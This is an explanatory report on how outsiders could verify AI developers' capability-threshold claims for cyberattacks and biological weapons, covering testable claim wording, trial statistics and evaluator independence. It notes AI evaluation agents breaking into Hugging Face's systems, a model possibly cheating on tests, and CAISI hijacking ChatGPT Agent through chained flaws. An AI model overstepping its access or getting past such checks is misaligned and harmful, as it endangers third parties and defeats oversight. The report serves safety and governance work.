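# Verifying AI capability thresholds from outside without publishing sensitive details

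## Capability thresholds, outside checks and sensitive details

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers specified precautions. AI developers include these thresholds in their safety policies, and a California law now requires the largest developers to do so. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, surveyed these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The abilities that appear most often are helping with biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research.

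When a developer announces that a model is above or below a capability threshold, people outside the company have good reason to want the claim checked. But much of the evidence is dangerous, secret, or worthless once published. If a model can help someone build a weapon, the records of a good test of that ability will include part of the instructions.

### Two pairs of thresholds in current use

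OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for severe risks, calls its top two levels of dangerous capability High and Critical. It bars OpenAI from releasing a model at High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model at Critical, it requires such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

In cybersecurity, the Critical level depends on how much a model can do without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them with no human involved, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only the goal. High is one level below. Particle News, a news aggregator, summarised it as the ability to produce working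 zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers do not yet know about) or to assist stealthy intrusions into company networks. On that description, the levels differ mostly in breadth and in how much a person still has to do.

OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High and, in *Path to Astra*, its later model Astra at Critical. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (November 2026), its specialised model GPT-6 Cyber helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

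Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers known weapons, and a model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. CB-2 covers new weapons, and a model crosses it if it can substitute for the rare specialists now needed to invent them. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, a pool of perhaps a few hundred such specialists worldwide, and harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

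At CB-1, Anthropic promises to block dangerous requests with filters, keep searching for ways around those filters, and protect the model weights, the learned numbers that let whoever holds them run the model. At CB-2, it promises protections at least as strong over a wider set of uses. Gentic.news reports that Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models meet CB-1 but not CB-2, and introduced protective measures for both anyway.

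All four levels concern what a model *can* do. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still be above a threshold, because someone may bypass the refusals or steal the weights and remove the refusals.

### Where thresholds came from

METR proposed such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. It was based on a promise, which Anthropic describes as "if-then", to bring in stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of capability. OpenAI followed in December 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies, and four more joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies, nine of which contained capability thresholds.

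Today's frameworks use thresholds less uniformly than that history suggests. Since a rewrite in February 2026, Anthropic has presented the full set of precautions at each threshold as a recommendation to the whole industry. It lists its own plans separately and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, because if a careful company stopped, less careful ones would set the pace. OpenAI kept its levels, but *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the framework was under revision. By November, OpenAI was describing two safety reviews in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), one before a research model is released to employees and another before it reaches the public. According to *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, a Ukrainian news report by РБК-Україна,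 the company has also called on the other leading developers to agree on shared thresholds and to prove their safeguards before crossing each one.

### Why a developer's own word is not enough

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give two reasons to distrust developers' self-assessments. First, a developer cannot foresee every risk its system poses to the outside world, and close-knit teams tend to dismiss their own doubts. Second, the company that decides when its product is too risky to sell is also competing on capability, speed and market share, which puts pressure on its safety staff to narrow their questions or sign off early. More openness would help, but the authors doubt it could be enough, because many important details are rightly confidential and take an expert to interpret.

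A recent failure at Anthropic required no bad faith. In August 2026 the company published its *Risk Report* (2026), one of the periodic assessments that its policy requires. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the company disclosed there that its bioweapon filters had not covered many exchanges with contractors, and that it revised its February verdict. The Russian technology site iXBT explains the cause in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). About 50,000 contractors were using platforms that collect human feedback on the models. From May 2025 to April 2026, a software flag meant only for employees switched off both blocking and logging on those platforms, so the traffic reached no monitoring system. The February report came out during this period and did not treat the platforms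 as a source of risk. When Anthropic reviewed the raw transcripts, it found 1,197 suspicious ones, more than half of them from its own teams, and no clear malicious use. It conceded that the discovery made other unknown problems more likely.

This case supports outside checks somewhat less than a headline would suggest. The fault was in a safeguard and was unrelated to whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, and Anthropic found and published it without being forced to. A verifier who relied on the same logs would have missed it too. Still, a developer made a sincere public statement about its own defences that was wrong, and outside readers could not have noticed.

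A developer also writes the threshold it uses to assess itself. In May 2026 Anthropic changed its definition for novel weapons, which had been about assisting teams of experts and is now about substituting for a specialist. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, while iXBT describes it as a loosening. Judging by the wording alone, iXBT seems to be right, since a model might help a team a great deal without being able to replace a specialist. There may be good reasons for the new wording, but Anthropic didn't need any outsider's agreement to adopt it.

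There is some direct evidence that outside testers find safety problems. Brundage and colleagues point to problems found by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government bodies that test models before release. Developers then fixed those problems.

### Evaluation, verification and audit

People often use these three words as if they meant the same thing. Brundage and colleagues separate them as follows:

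- Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it.
- Verification is the activity of confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Their example is a figure for the computing power used in training.
- An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims by a qualified party, who then gives assurance that the stated information is accurate, that the organisation meets the relevant standards, or both.

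The evaluations that matter for thresholds are tests and studies of what a model can do or tends to do. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that on a capture-the-flag exercise, a contest in breaking into practice systems, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. These scores alone do not show whether a model is at High or Critical, and OpenAI's definition of Critical contains no percentage, so somebody has to argue from the score to the level. OpenAI responded at the time by planning as though each new model could reach High.

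Verification starts with a claim, such as "this model is below Critical in cybersecurity". A verifier is a person or body outside the developer that checks the claim against evidence. The verifier may run new evaluations, repeat the developer's, or review records and interview staff. An audit is broader and can also cover the company's security, internal use of models and decision-making. Brundage and colleagues propose audits that combine verification and evaluation by third parties with deep, secure access to non-public information. These audits have four assurance levels, based on how much the auditor takes on trust.

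Secrecy becomes a practical problem when outside evaluators need more access than the public product gives them. A developer can evaluate its own model without exposing secrets to anyone new, and outsiders can test the public product without learning any, but neither kind of evaluation gives an overseer much to rely on.

### Five kinds of sensitive detail

Sensitive details are facts whose release would do harm. They belong to different people and are secret for different reasons, so treating them as a single category would be a mistake.

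| Kind | Example | Who controls it | Reason for secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge | A workable route to a pathogen that a model produced in a test | No rightful owner; whoever holds it has to guard it | Any reader could use it to do harm |
| Trade secrets | The method by which a company trained its model | The developer | Rivals could copy it |
| Security information | The weights, or the exact workings of a filter | The developer | A thief could run the model; an attacker could get past the filter |
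| Classified facts | What an intelligence service knows about a foreign weapons programme | A government | The law forbids release, which could expose sources or help an enemy |
| Test items | Unpublished questions in a biology test | The verifier, or whoever wrote the test | A developer could train a model on them, and the score would then mean little |

In practice, these kinds of detail differ in who can agree to share them. A developer can show a trade secret to a verifier under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic intends to share extensively in this way. In a full external review, reviewers would see its risk reports with nothing removed except what the law or the protection of its legal rights requires. A developer can't make the same agreement about a classified fact, because only the government concerned can release it. Permission doesn't make hazardous knowledge safe to share,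 because the people it could harm are not party to the agreement.

Test items reverse the usual direction of secrecy because the verifier must keep them hidden from the developer. Brundage and colleagues similarly write that auditors should guard their criteria against gaming.

Sensitive details also stay sensitive for different lengths of time. CNA reports that OpenAI gave Linux maintainers 304 critical findings about the software, with proposed fixes. Once everyone has installed a fix, the flaw is of little use to an attacker. A recipe for a pathogen stays dangerous, while a test question can lose its value the first time the wrong person reads it.

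A general description can be safe to publish even when the details are not. Anthropic (2026) maintains an online list of planned defences, first published in October 2024, and says it describes them only at a high level to avoid weakening them. For example, the list includes a plan to plant fake model weights to catch intruders, but not where they will be placed.

Of the five, trade secrets probably leave the most room for abuse, because the party that invokes the secrecy is also the party under examination. But any omission can mislead. Anthropic gave its own model Mythos 5 access to internal documents and had it review the August risk report. The resulting review, as iXBT relates, called the report mostly candid but objected that it left out the most informative incident entirely. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. (Anthropic's policy gives personal privacy as another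 ground for redaction. That matters in any report, but it seldom bears on whether a model has crossed a threshold.)

### Who has to act on the answer

An overseer is whoever must act on the result of a check. Inside a company, the first overseers are its leaders. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, receive the report afterwards. Both must expressly approve it when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose, and the trust can demand an external review. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's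 decisions.

Governments have to decide whether to intervene, and several bills in the United States would determine who may do so and when. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to suspend a model under a draft circulated by Anthropic, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The judge could suspend it only if there were an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. A bill in the House of Representatives would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. Officials deciding whether to intervene need an answer quickly (the Anthropic draft gives an outside evaluator 72 hours to report an imminent threat) and enough of the evidence to defend an order in court.

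Customers, insurers, investors and the public also have to decide whether to use a model, cover it, fund it or demand new rules for it. They need the conclusion and some reason to believe the person who reached it, but not sensitive details such as a pathogen recipe. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest full reports for boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and summaries or redacted versions for everyone else.

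### The order of the work

First, the developer or a regulator states the claim about the threshold precisely enough that an outsider could find it false. The parties then choose a verifier and agree on the terms, including who pays and who may publish. Next, they decide how much of the model and the company's records the verifier will see. The verifier then tests the model, if necessary using technical methods that hide the weights from the verifier and the test questions from the developer. Finally, the verifier divides the findings among the public, trusted officials and the developer.

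An overseer can act on the result only at that point, by making each wider release of the model depend on it and by limiting how many copies run and on whose machines. The law determines which of these steps a developer is required to take. Some advocates also hope that companies and states able to trust such checks will less often face a strategic shock, the sudden discovery of a capability that changes the balance of power.

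## Writing a threshold claim that an outsider can test

Published capability thresholds tend to depend on an adverb. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, quotes Google's threshold for a model "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats" and OpenAI's for one that gives "meaningfully improved assistance". Anthropic's current CB-1 threshold also depends on the word "significantly". Suppose a trial finds that 10% of novices complete a task without the model and 20% complete it with the model. Two readers could disagree about whether that increase is significant, and neither could prove the other wrong.

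Vague wording did little harm at first because, as Karnofsky points out, a model that does badly on easy tests is far below the threshold on almost any reading of it. The wording starts to matter once models pass the easy tests, because somebody has to design harder ones, and the policy gives little guidance on how hard they should be.

A precise threshold can be awkward for a developer whose model exceeds it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that xAI included specific capability thresholds in a draft of its safety framework but removed them from the final version in August 2025, and that its model Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. xAI may have had other reasons for the change, but outsiders can't use the final version to show that a model has crossed a threshold, as they could have with the draft.

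### From "significantly helps a novice" to a testable claim

A verifier would need to settle eight things before testing the claim "our model does not significantly help a novice to make a biological weapon".

- The exact model version. "Mythos" alone doesn't identify a model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes, released Mythos 5 in June. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Mythos Preview and got different results. A digital fingerprint computed from the weights would settle which one a claim is about.
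- Whether safeguards are on. A safeguards-off model, with its refusals and filters removed, reveals what a thief or a successful jailbreaker would get. When AISI and its American counterpart CAISI compared models in July 2026, they tested the closed American ones this way, although the public versions have safeguards, as UK AISI / CAISI (2026) explain.
- The tools and the budget. For software agents the budget is mostly a number of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The starting state of the target matters too. In RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, researchers describe one model saving time and money by building on a break-in that a different model had begun.
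- The assumed attacker. Karnofsky's version has a college education, a moderate amount of time and money, and no deep expertise.
- The comparison without AI. The usual baseline is search engines and textbooks. Several developers instead measure risk against competitors' models, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let the whole industry's standards slide together. Karnofsky avoids a sliding baseline in some of his own thresholds by fixing a date, such as what a well-funded team of top experts could do as of 2023.
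- The pass mark, which replaces the adverb with a number.
- The confidence required, meaning how small the chance must be that luck produced the result.
- An expiry date. Developers keep training their models, and other people keep building better tools for them.

The direct experiment would give novices a model and ask them to make and release a weapon, which nobody can do. Karnofsky suggests a harmless stand-in, such as laboratory work on a pathogen that can't spread between people but presents similar difficulties. With that substitution, and with numbers chosen purely for illustration, the claim becomes:

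> The checkpoint with this fingerprint, with safeguards off and web search on, raises the share of people who complete the stand-in procedure within eight weeks by less than 15 percentage points (one-sided 95% upper confidence limit). The participants have a science degree but no laboratory training, and they work alone. The comparison group has search engines and textbooks but no AI model. The claim expires after six months, or immediately if the developer trains the model further or gives it new tools.

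An outsider with the model, a laboratory and enough volunteers could now check whether this claim is false. The number of volunteers needed depends heavily on the pass mark. If 10% of people succeed with or without the model, a standard calculation shows that a 15-point pass mark requires about 50 people in each group for an 80% chance of confirming the claim. A 10-point mark requires about 110 per group, and a 5-point mark about 445. The 15-point mark makes the trial affordable, but a model that raised novices' success from 10% to 24% would meet the claim while more than doubling their chances. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many people would try.

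Few published results are nearly this detailed. An exception is AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, given 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's collection. The estimate specifies the model, budget, reliability and type of task. It leaves out the attacker, the pass mark and the expiry date, which only a threshold claim needs.

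### Crossed, ruled out, or neither

One sound demonstration can show that a model has a capability. Ruling a capability out is harder, because the verifier must give reasons to think that an attacker of the stated kind would fail even with methods the verifier never tried.

The novice trial has three possible outcomes. If the whole confidence interval for the rise lies above 15 points, the model has crossed the threshold. If the interval lies entirely below 15 points, the verifier has ruled the threshold out, at least under the stated conditions. If the interval includes 15, the result is "cannot rule out".

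That third answer, "cannot rule out", needs a consequence agreed beforehand. A small, careless trial produces a wide interval and will nearly always end in this answer. If the developer may then carry on as though the model were below the threshold, it has an incentive to test badly. Requiring the precautions to take effect instead gives it a reason to run a better test. OpenAI's decision to plan for High with every new model came close to this rule.

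*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, describes three ways to argue that a model is below a threshold, in rising order of effort. A relative assessment shows that the new model is generally weaker than an older one already judged safe. This takes little effort, but it doesn't work for a model stronger than all its predecessors, and those models most need checking. For those, evaluators can use a bottleneck assessment, in which they identify a skill that experts think novices lack, such as laboratory technique, and show that the model doesn't supply it. In a threat simulation, people attempt a long stretch of the attack with and without the model, as in the novice trial, so evaluators don't have to assume that any particular skill is the obstacle.

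AISI published a template in November 2024 for writing out this kind of "inability" argument for cyberattacks. Writing out the argument lets an outside verifier see each assumption. For example, the verifier can accept the test scores but still dispute the inference that a model that failed the laboratory questions could not help a novice in a laboratory.

### Tripwires and early warnings

Karnofsky calls a capability threshold a tripwire. He asks that each one meet five conditions:

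1. It connects to a plausible account of how the harm would happen.
2. The precautions are hard enough to need preparation.
3. Without them the damage could be very high (he looked for a real chance of more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion).
4. The description is clear enough to guide the design of a test.
5. The capability might arrive fairly soon.

His candidates include advising a non-expert on a chemical or biological weapon, raising a middling state's cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services, and automating AI research. He offers them as a sketch and concedes that the damage estimates for the cyber tripwires are weaker than those for some of the others.

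Karnofsky adds to the fourth condition the idea of a limit eval, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice, such as the novice trial. Easier tests then need only measure something a model must have to pass the limit eval, so that failing an easier test is evidence that the model would fail the limit eval too. A model that passes the limit eval may still lack the real-world ability, because a terrorist would work in different conditions from those in a laboratory. But no practical test remains that could settle the question, and he argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and take precautions.

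A developer that starts preparing only when a model reaches the threshold will be late. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length grows about 2.4 times in six months. If the threshold were ten-hour tasks and a developer tested every six months, a model measured at just over four hours could reach the threshold by the next test. If the developer also needed six months to strengthen its security, the warning level would have to be about 1.7 hours. Even that might have been too late in 2026, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded the trend.

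Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) proposes a different kind of warning mark. A precursory capability is a smaller skill that a model must have before it can have the dangerous one. Apollo arranges these skills in zones, from basic abilities up to the "red line" at which the risk becomes unacceptable. Developers would report each skill to government institutes as soon as they found it, before releasing the model. The institutes would guard the information more closely the nearer the skill was to the red line, and would alert one another only if the recipient's security was good enough. This helps preserve secrecy, because an institute can tell another that a model has reached a certain zone without sharing the transcripts.

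The objection to cheap tests and precursors is that both are proxies, and a proxy can mislead in either direction. A model may answer questions about pathogens well but be useless to someone doing laboratory work, or it may lack a supposedly essential skill but help its user reach the goal in a way that doesn't require it. Automated grading makes this worse. *Best Practice*, from the government institutes of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that grading answers automatically pushes evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can score, and away from what they wanted to know.

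AISI ran into a proxy problem with Cooling Tower, a simulated attack meant to test whether models can attack industrial control equipment. Mythos Preview failed it in April 2026, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. A newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts the following month.

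Defenders of proxies have some good replies. Karnofsky would use an easy test mainly for reassurance, so a pass would only lead to a harder test. The Frontier Model Forum suggests occasionally running a trial with human participants to check that a supposed bottleneck really is one. The International Network recommends measuring the components of a skill separately and comparing automatic grades with human ones on a sample. These measures deal fairly well with false alarms but less well with unforeseen routes. Apollo defines precursors as indispensable, but somebody still has to show that a particular skill meets that definition, and the evidence is usually expert opinion about how people have done the job in the past.

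### The risk models behind the pass mark

Choosing a pass mark requires a risk model, which describes how an ability would lead to harm, how often, and how severe the harm would be. If the pass mark is 15 points, a verifier who can't see the risk model can check whether an AI model scored below 15, but not whether 15 was a sensible choice.

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' published frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On risk modelling, Meta scored 41%, xAI scored 31%, and the other ten scored between 4% and 29%. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios or chains of causes. No company published the probability or severity it assigned to any scenario, and all twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. An outsider could validate very little from these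 documents, because they contain no figures to recalculate and most contain no chain of events to dispute.

Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Low scores were to be expected because the criteria came from much older industries. The study also scored only what companies had written down, so a developer with careful private risk models would score badly, and one that ignored its own promises could score well. The scoring involved judgement, too. The study gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 21%, whereas another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave them 20% and 5% because it counted more than the frameworks. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's score predates the February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

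### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

AISI's best-known cyber test, The Last Ones, is a mock corporate network on which a model must carry out a whole attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a network of about 20 machines across four sub-networks. The model starts with a foothold inside and has to explore, steal passwords, move from machine to machine, reverse-engineer programs, and finally copy sensitive data out of a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the full attack into 32 steps across nine milestones. The model works through a simple agent program with standard hacking tools and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

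No model had finished the attack before April 2026, when Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and remarked that large jumps in ability don't always require a new model release. The table adds 95% confidence intervals, calculated here from the counts.

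| Model | Reported | Completed attacks | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Kimi K3 | August 2026 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

The GPT-5.5 count changed between reports. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gave AISI's figure as 2 of 10. AISI's later post gave 3 of 10 and did not explain the difference. By August, UK AISI / CAISI reported a best result of 7 of 10.

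AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has directed it to them and given it access. AISI does not make this claim about well-defended networks. The simulated network has no human defenders or defensive software, the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a path to the goal. So even completing the simulation in ten out of ten attempts would not show that a model had reached OpenAI's Critical level, which concerns well-protected and hardened targets, or that it could avoid detection. AISI is building simulated networks with defences, and RAND also recommends tests with active defenders.

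The token limit also affects the result. Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, and AISI expects it would go further with more. A claim that a model "cannot complete the attack" would therefore have to include the token limit, and an overseer would have to ask whether a real attacker could afford more tokens.

### What ten attempts can establish

The intervals in the table are wide because ten attempts are few. For 3 successes in 10, the interval runs from 7% to 65%. A model with a true success rate of 7% would succeed 3 or more times in only 2.5% of such tests, and a model with a true rate of 65% would succeed 3 or fewer times in only 2.5% of them. Any rate in between is reasonably compatible with the result.

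How much this matters depends on the claim. One genuine success is enough to show that a model "can complete the attack at all". Neither 3 nor 6 successes in 10 attempts is enough to show whether it "completes the attack at least half the time", because both intervals contain 50%, though both exclude 90%.

The counts of six and three successes don't show that the newer checkpoint is better. If the two checkpoints were equally able, nine successes in twenty attempts would split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. AISI has other grounds for calling the newer one stronger, chiefly its success on Cooling Tower, but an overseer shown only the two counts shouldn't conclude that the success rate has doubled.

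If the true rate were 30%, a verifier would need around 40 attempts to have a good chance of showing that it was below half. AISI put the cost of a full run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at roughly $85, so 40 would cost about $3,400, which is small compared with the harm a wrong decision could do. Time may be a tighter constraint than money. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that keeps testing where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise enough. The underlying paper, *Knowing When to Stop*, reports savings of 57% to 97% of the planned trials in an example with 200 test items and ten rounds. The method is more conservative with weak models, for which rare successes matter most. The parties would have to fix the stopping rule in advance. Otherwise, one of them could keep testing until the count suited it.

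A model that fails every attempt in a test may still have a true success rate well above zero. Suppose it fails all 20 attempts. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 20 straight failures is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 14%, the one-sided 95% upper bound. The verifier can then say with 95% confidence that the model succeeds less than 14% of the time. But attackers can try repeatedly, and at a 14% success rate, ten tries give a 78% chance of at least one success. The verifier would need 59 straight failures to lower the upper bound to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

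These bounds account only for luck, not for weak elicitation (too little effort to bring out what the model can do) or for a model that cheats in the test. They also assume that the attempts resemble one another and what an attacker would face. UK AISI / CAISI reported zero successes for the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, where success meant the most serious kind of break-in. The strongest models succeeded on 20 of the 41 on average. The same formula gives Kimi K3 an upper bound of about 7%, but the 41 problems differed from one another, so the figure would apply only to similar flaws in the same piece of software.

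## Choosing the verifier and agreeing the terms

Even a well-written claim needs a competent verifier, working on terms that allow an honest report. Those terms became the subject of a public dispute in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside the developer with access to its internal systems. The companies then had to settle what the evaluators could see, whom they could question and what they could publish.

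### Who could do the checking

Government institutes have the strongest case for checking thresholds that concern weapons. Their staff can hold security clearances, so they can compare a model's answers with classified information. They can also be skilled enough to find attacks that a less expert verifier might miss. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. At first CAISI thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The combined attack worked about half the time and gave the attacker control of whatever systems the agent could reach in that session.

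The institutes' weakness is that they test OpenAI's models under voluntary agreements, and they answer to governments that may want their own country's companies to win.

Small specialist groups, most of them non-profits, do much of the remaining outside testing, and each covers only part of the field. According to its *Scheming research*, Apollo Research examined GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage in July 2026. Those tests would not show whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of several subjects, including long autonomous tasks, laboratory planning and cyberattacks.

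METR is the best known of these groups and takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Even so, AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that critics have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. One of those critics is David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. The field is so small that most people who understand the models well have worked with or alongside the people who build them.

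Commercial firms can supply far more staff. Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture has about 799,000 employees, and Faculty has worked for governments, defence and health services, so it may find security-cleared staff more easily than a small non-profit. But large firms also tend to have other business with the companies they evaluate. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025. A finding that hurt Anthropic could therefore cost Accenture money elsewhere.

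Audit and inspection bodies instead specialize in checking records against claims, under professional rules about independence. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) takes as its model the German inspection bodies known as TÜV, which began after a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect boilers. Such an auditor could establish whether the developer tested the model it says it tested, but would need help to judge whether the test was hard enough.

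A claim about a biological threshold would probably need more than one verifier. A government institute could compare the result with classified information, a specialist group could bring out the model's full ability, and an auditor could check the records.

### Who pays, and who chooses

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pay the verifier directly, as Anthropic does with Accenture. Koivula and Tlaie illustrate the danger with Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud. They add that, according to research on financial auditing, such incentives systematically bias findings towards what management wants. The other incentives they list include owning shares in the developer, depending on it for repeat contracts, and hoping to work there later.

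Anthropic accepts the general point. AFP reports that Anthropic justifies direct payment by the importance and urgency of the work, but says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

Koivula and Tlaie propose such a pool. Each leading developer would contribute a small share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, a share of 0.05%, for example, would be roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. This would break the commercial link between a developer and the group that examines it. Contributors could still influence the fund by threatening to leave, at least while membership is voluntary. The proposal also relies on the developers' own Frontier Model Forum to start the fund.

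In another arrangement, the developer pays for the audit, but a regulator or an accrediting body assigns the verifier. This needs no fund, and a verifier who displeases the developer doesn't lose the next assignment. But everyone has to trust the body that makes the assignments, and the verifier may still hope to sell the developer something else.

Finally, the verifier can refuse the developer's money. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the non-profit research lab is accepting no payment for its work, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks. Someone else then has to fund the salaries. Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropy unpredictable and too small for the purpose, and donors have their own interests, as the complaints about METR show.

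A verifier that refuses the developer's money still depends on the developer for access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

### What a given level of assurance allows a reader to conclude

AAL-1, the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels, is a time-limited audit of particular systems in which the auditor takes much of the company's information on trust. A reader can conclude from a clean result that competent outsiders found nothing wrong in what they saw, provided that the company was honest about what it showed them. At AAL-2 the auditor relies less on the company's word, so an honest mistake or a convenient omission is less likely to go unnoticed. At AAL-3 the auditor takes even less on trust, and a reader could reasonably rely on the result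 without having much confidence in the company.

AAL-4 means continuous checking designed to withstand deliberate deception, so a reader could believe the result even while suspecting the company of cheating. A rival state would want roughly that standard. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They think the higher levels need further research.

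The scale is useful mainly because reports with the same conclusion can differ greatly in credibility. For example, "We found no evidence that the model is at Critical" means little if the developer picked the transcripts.

### Minimum conditions

To give these negotiations a baseline, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, publishes a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for access, independence and transparency. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 in its final report to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. If other groups do the same, readers will be able to compare engagements.

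On 18 September 2026, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter about embedded evaluators. The number of signatories later passed 200. According to AFP, the letter's conditions for independence are that an evaluating organisation should not be owned or governed by a frontier AI company, have other significant business with one, or accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings. Reuters reports that the signatories also asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation.

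The condition on payment allows a fixed fee, so Anthropic could pay Accenture directly and still meet it. Their joint business group is harder to reconcile with the condition on other business.

### Six days at OpenAI

The dispute over terms began with an investigation that had almost no agreed terms. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigate what had happened.

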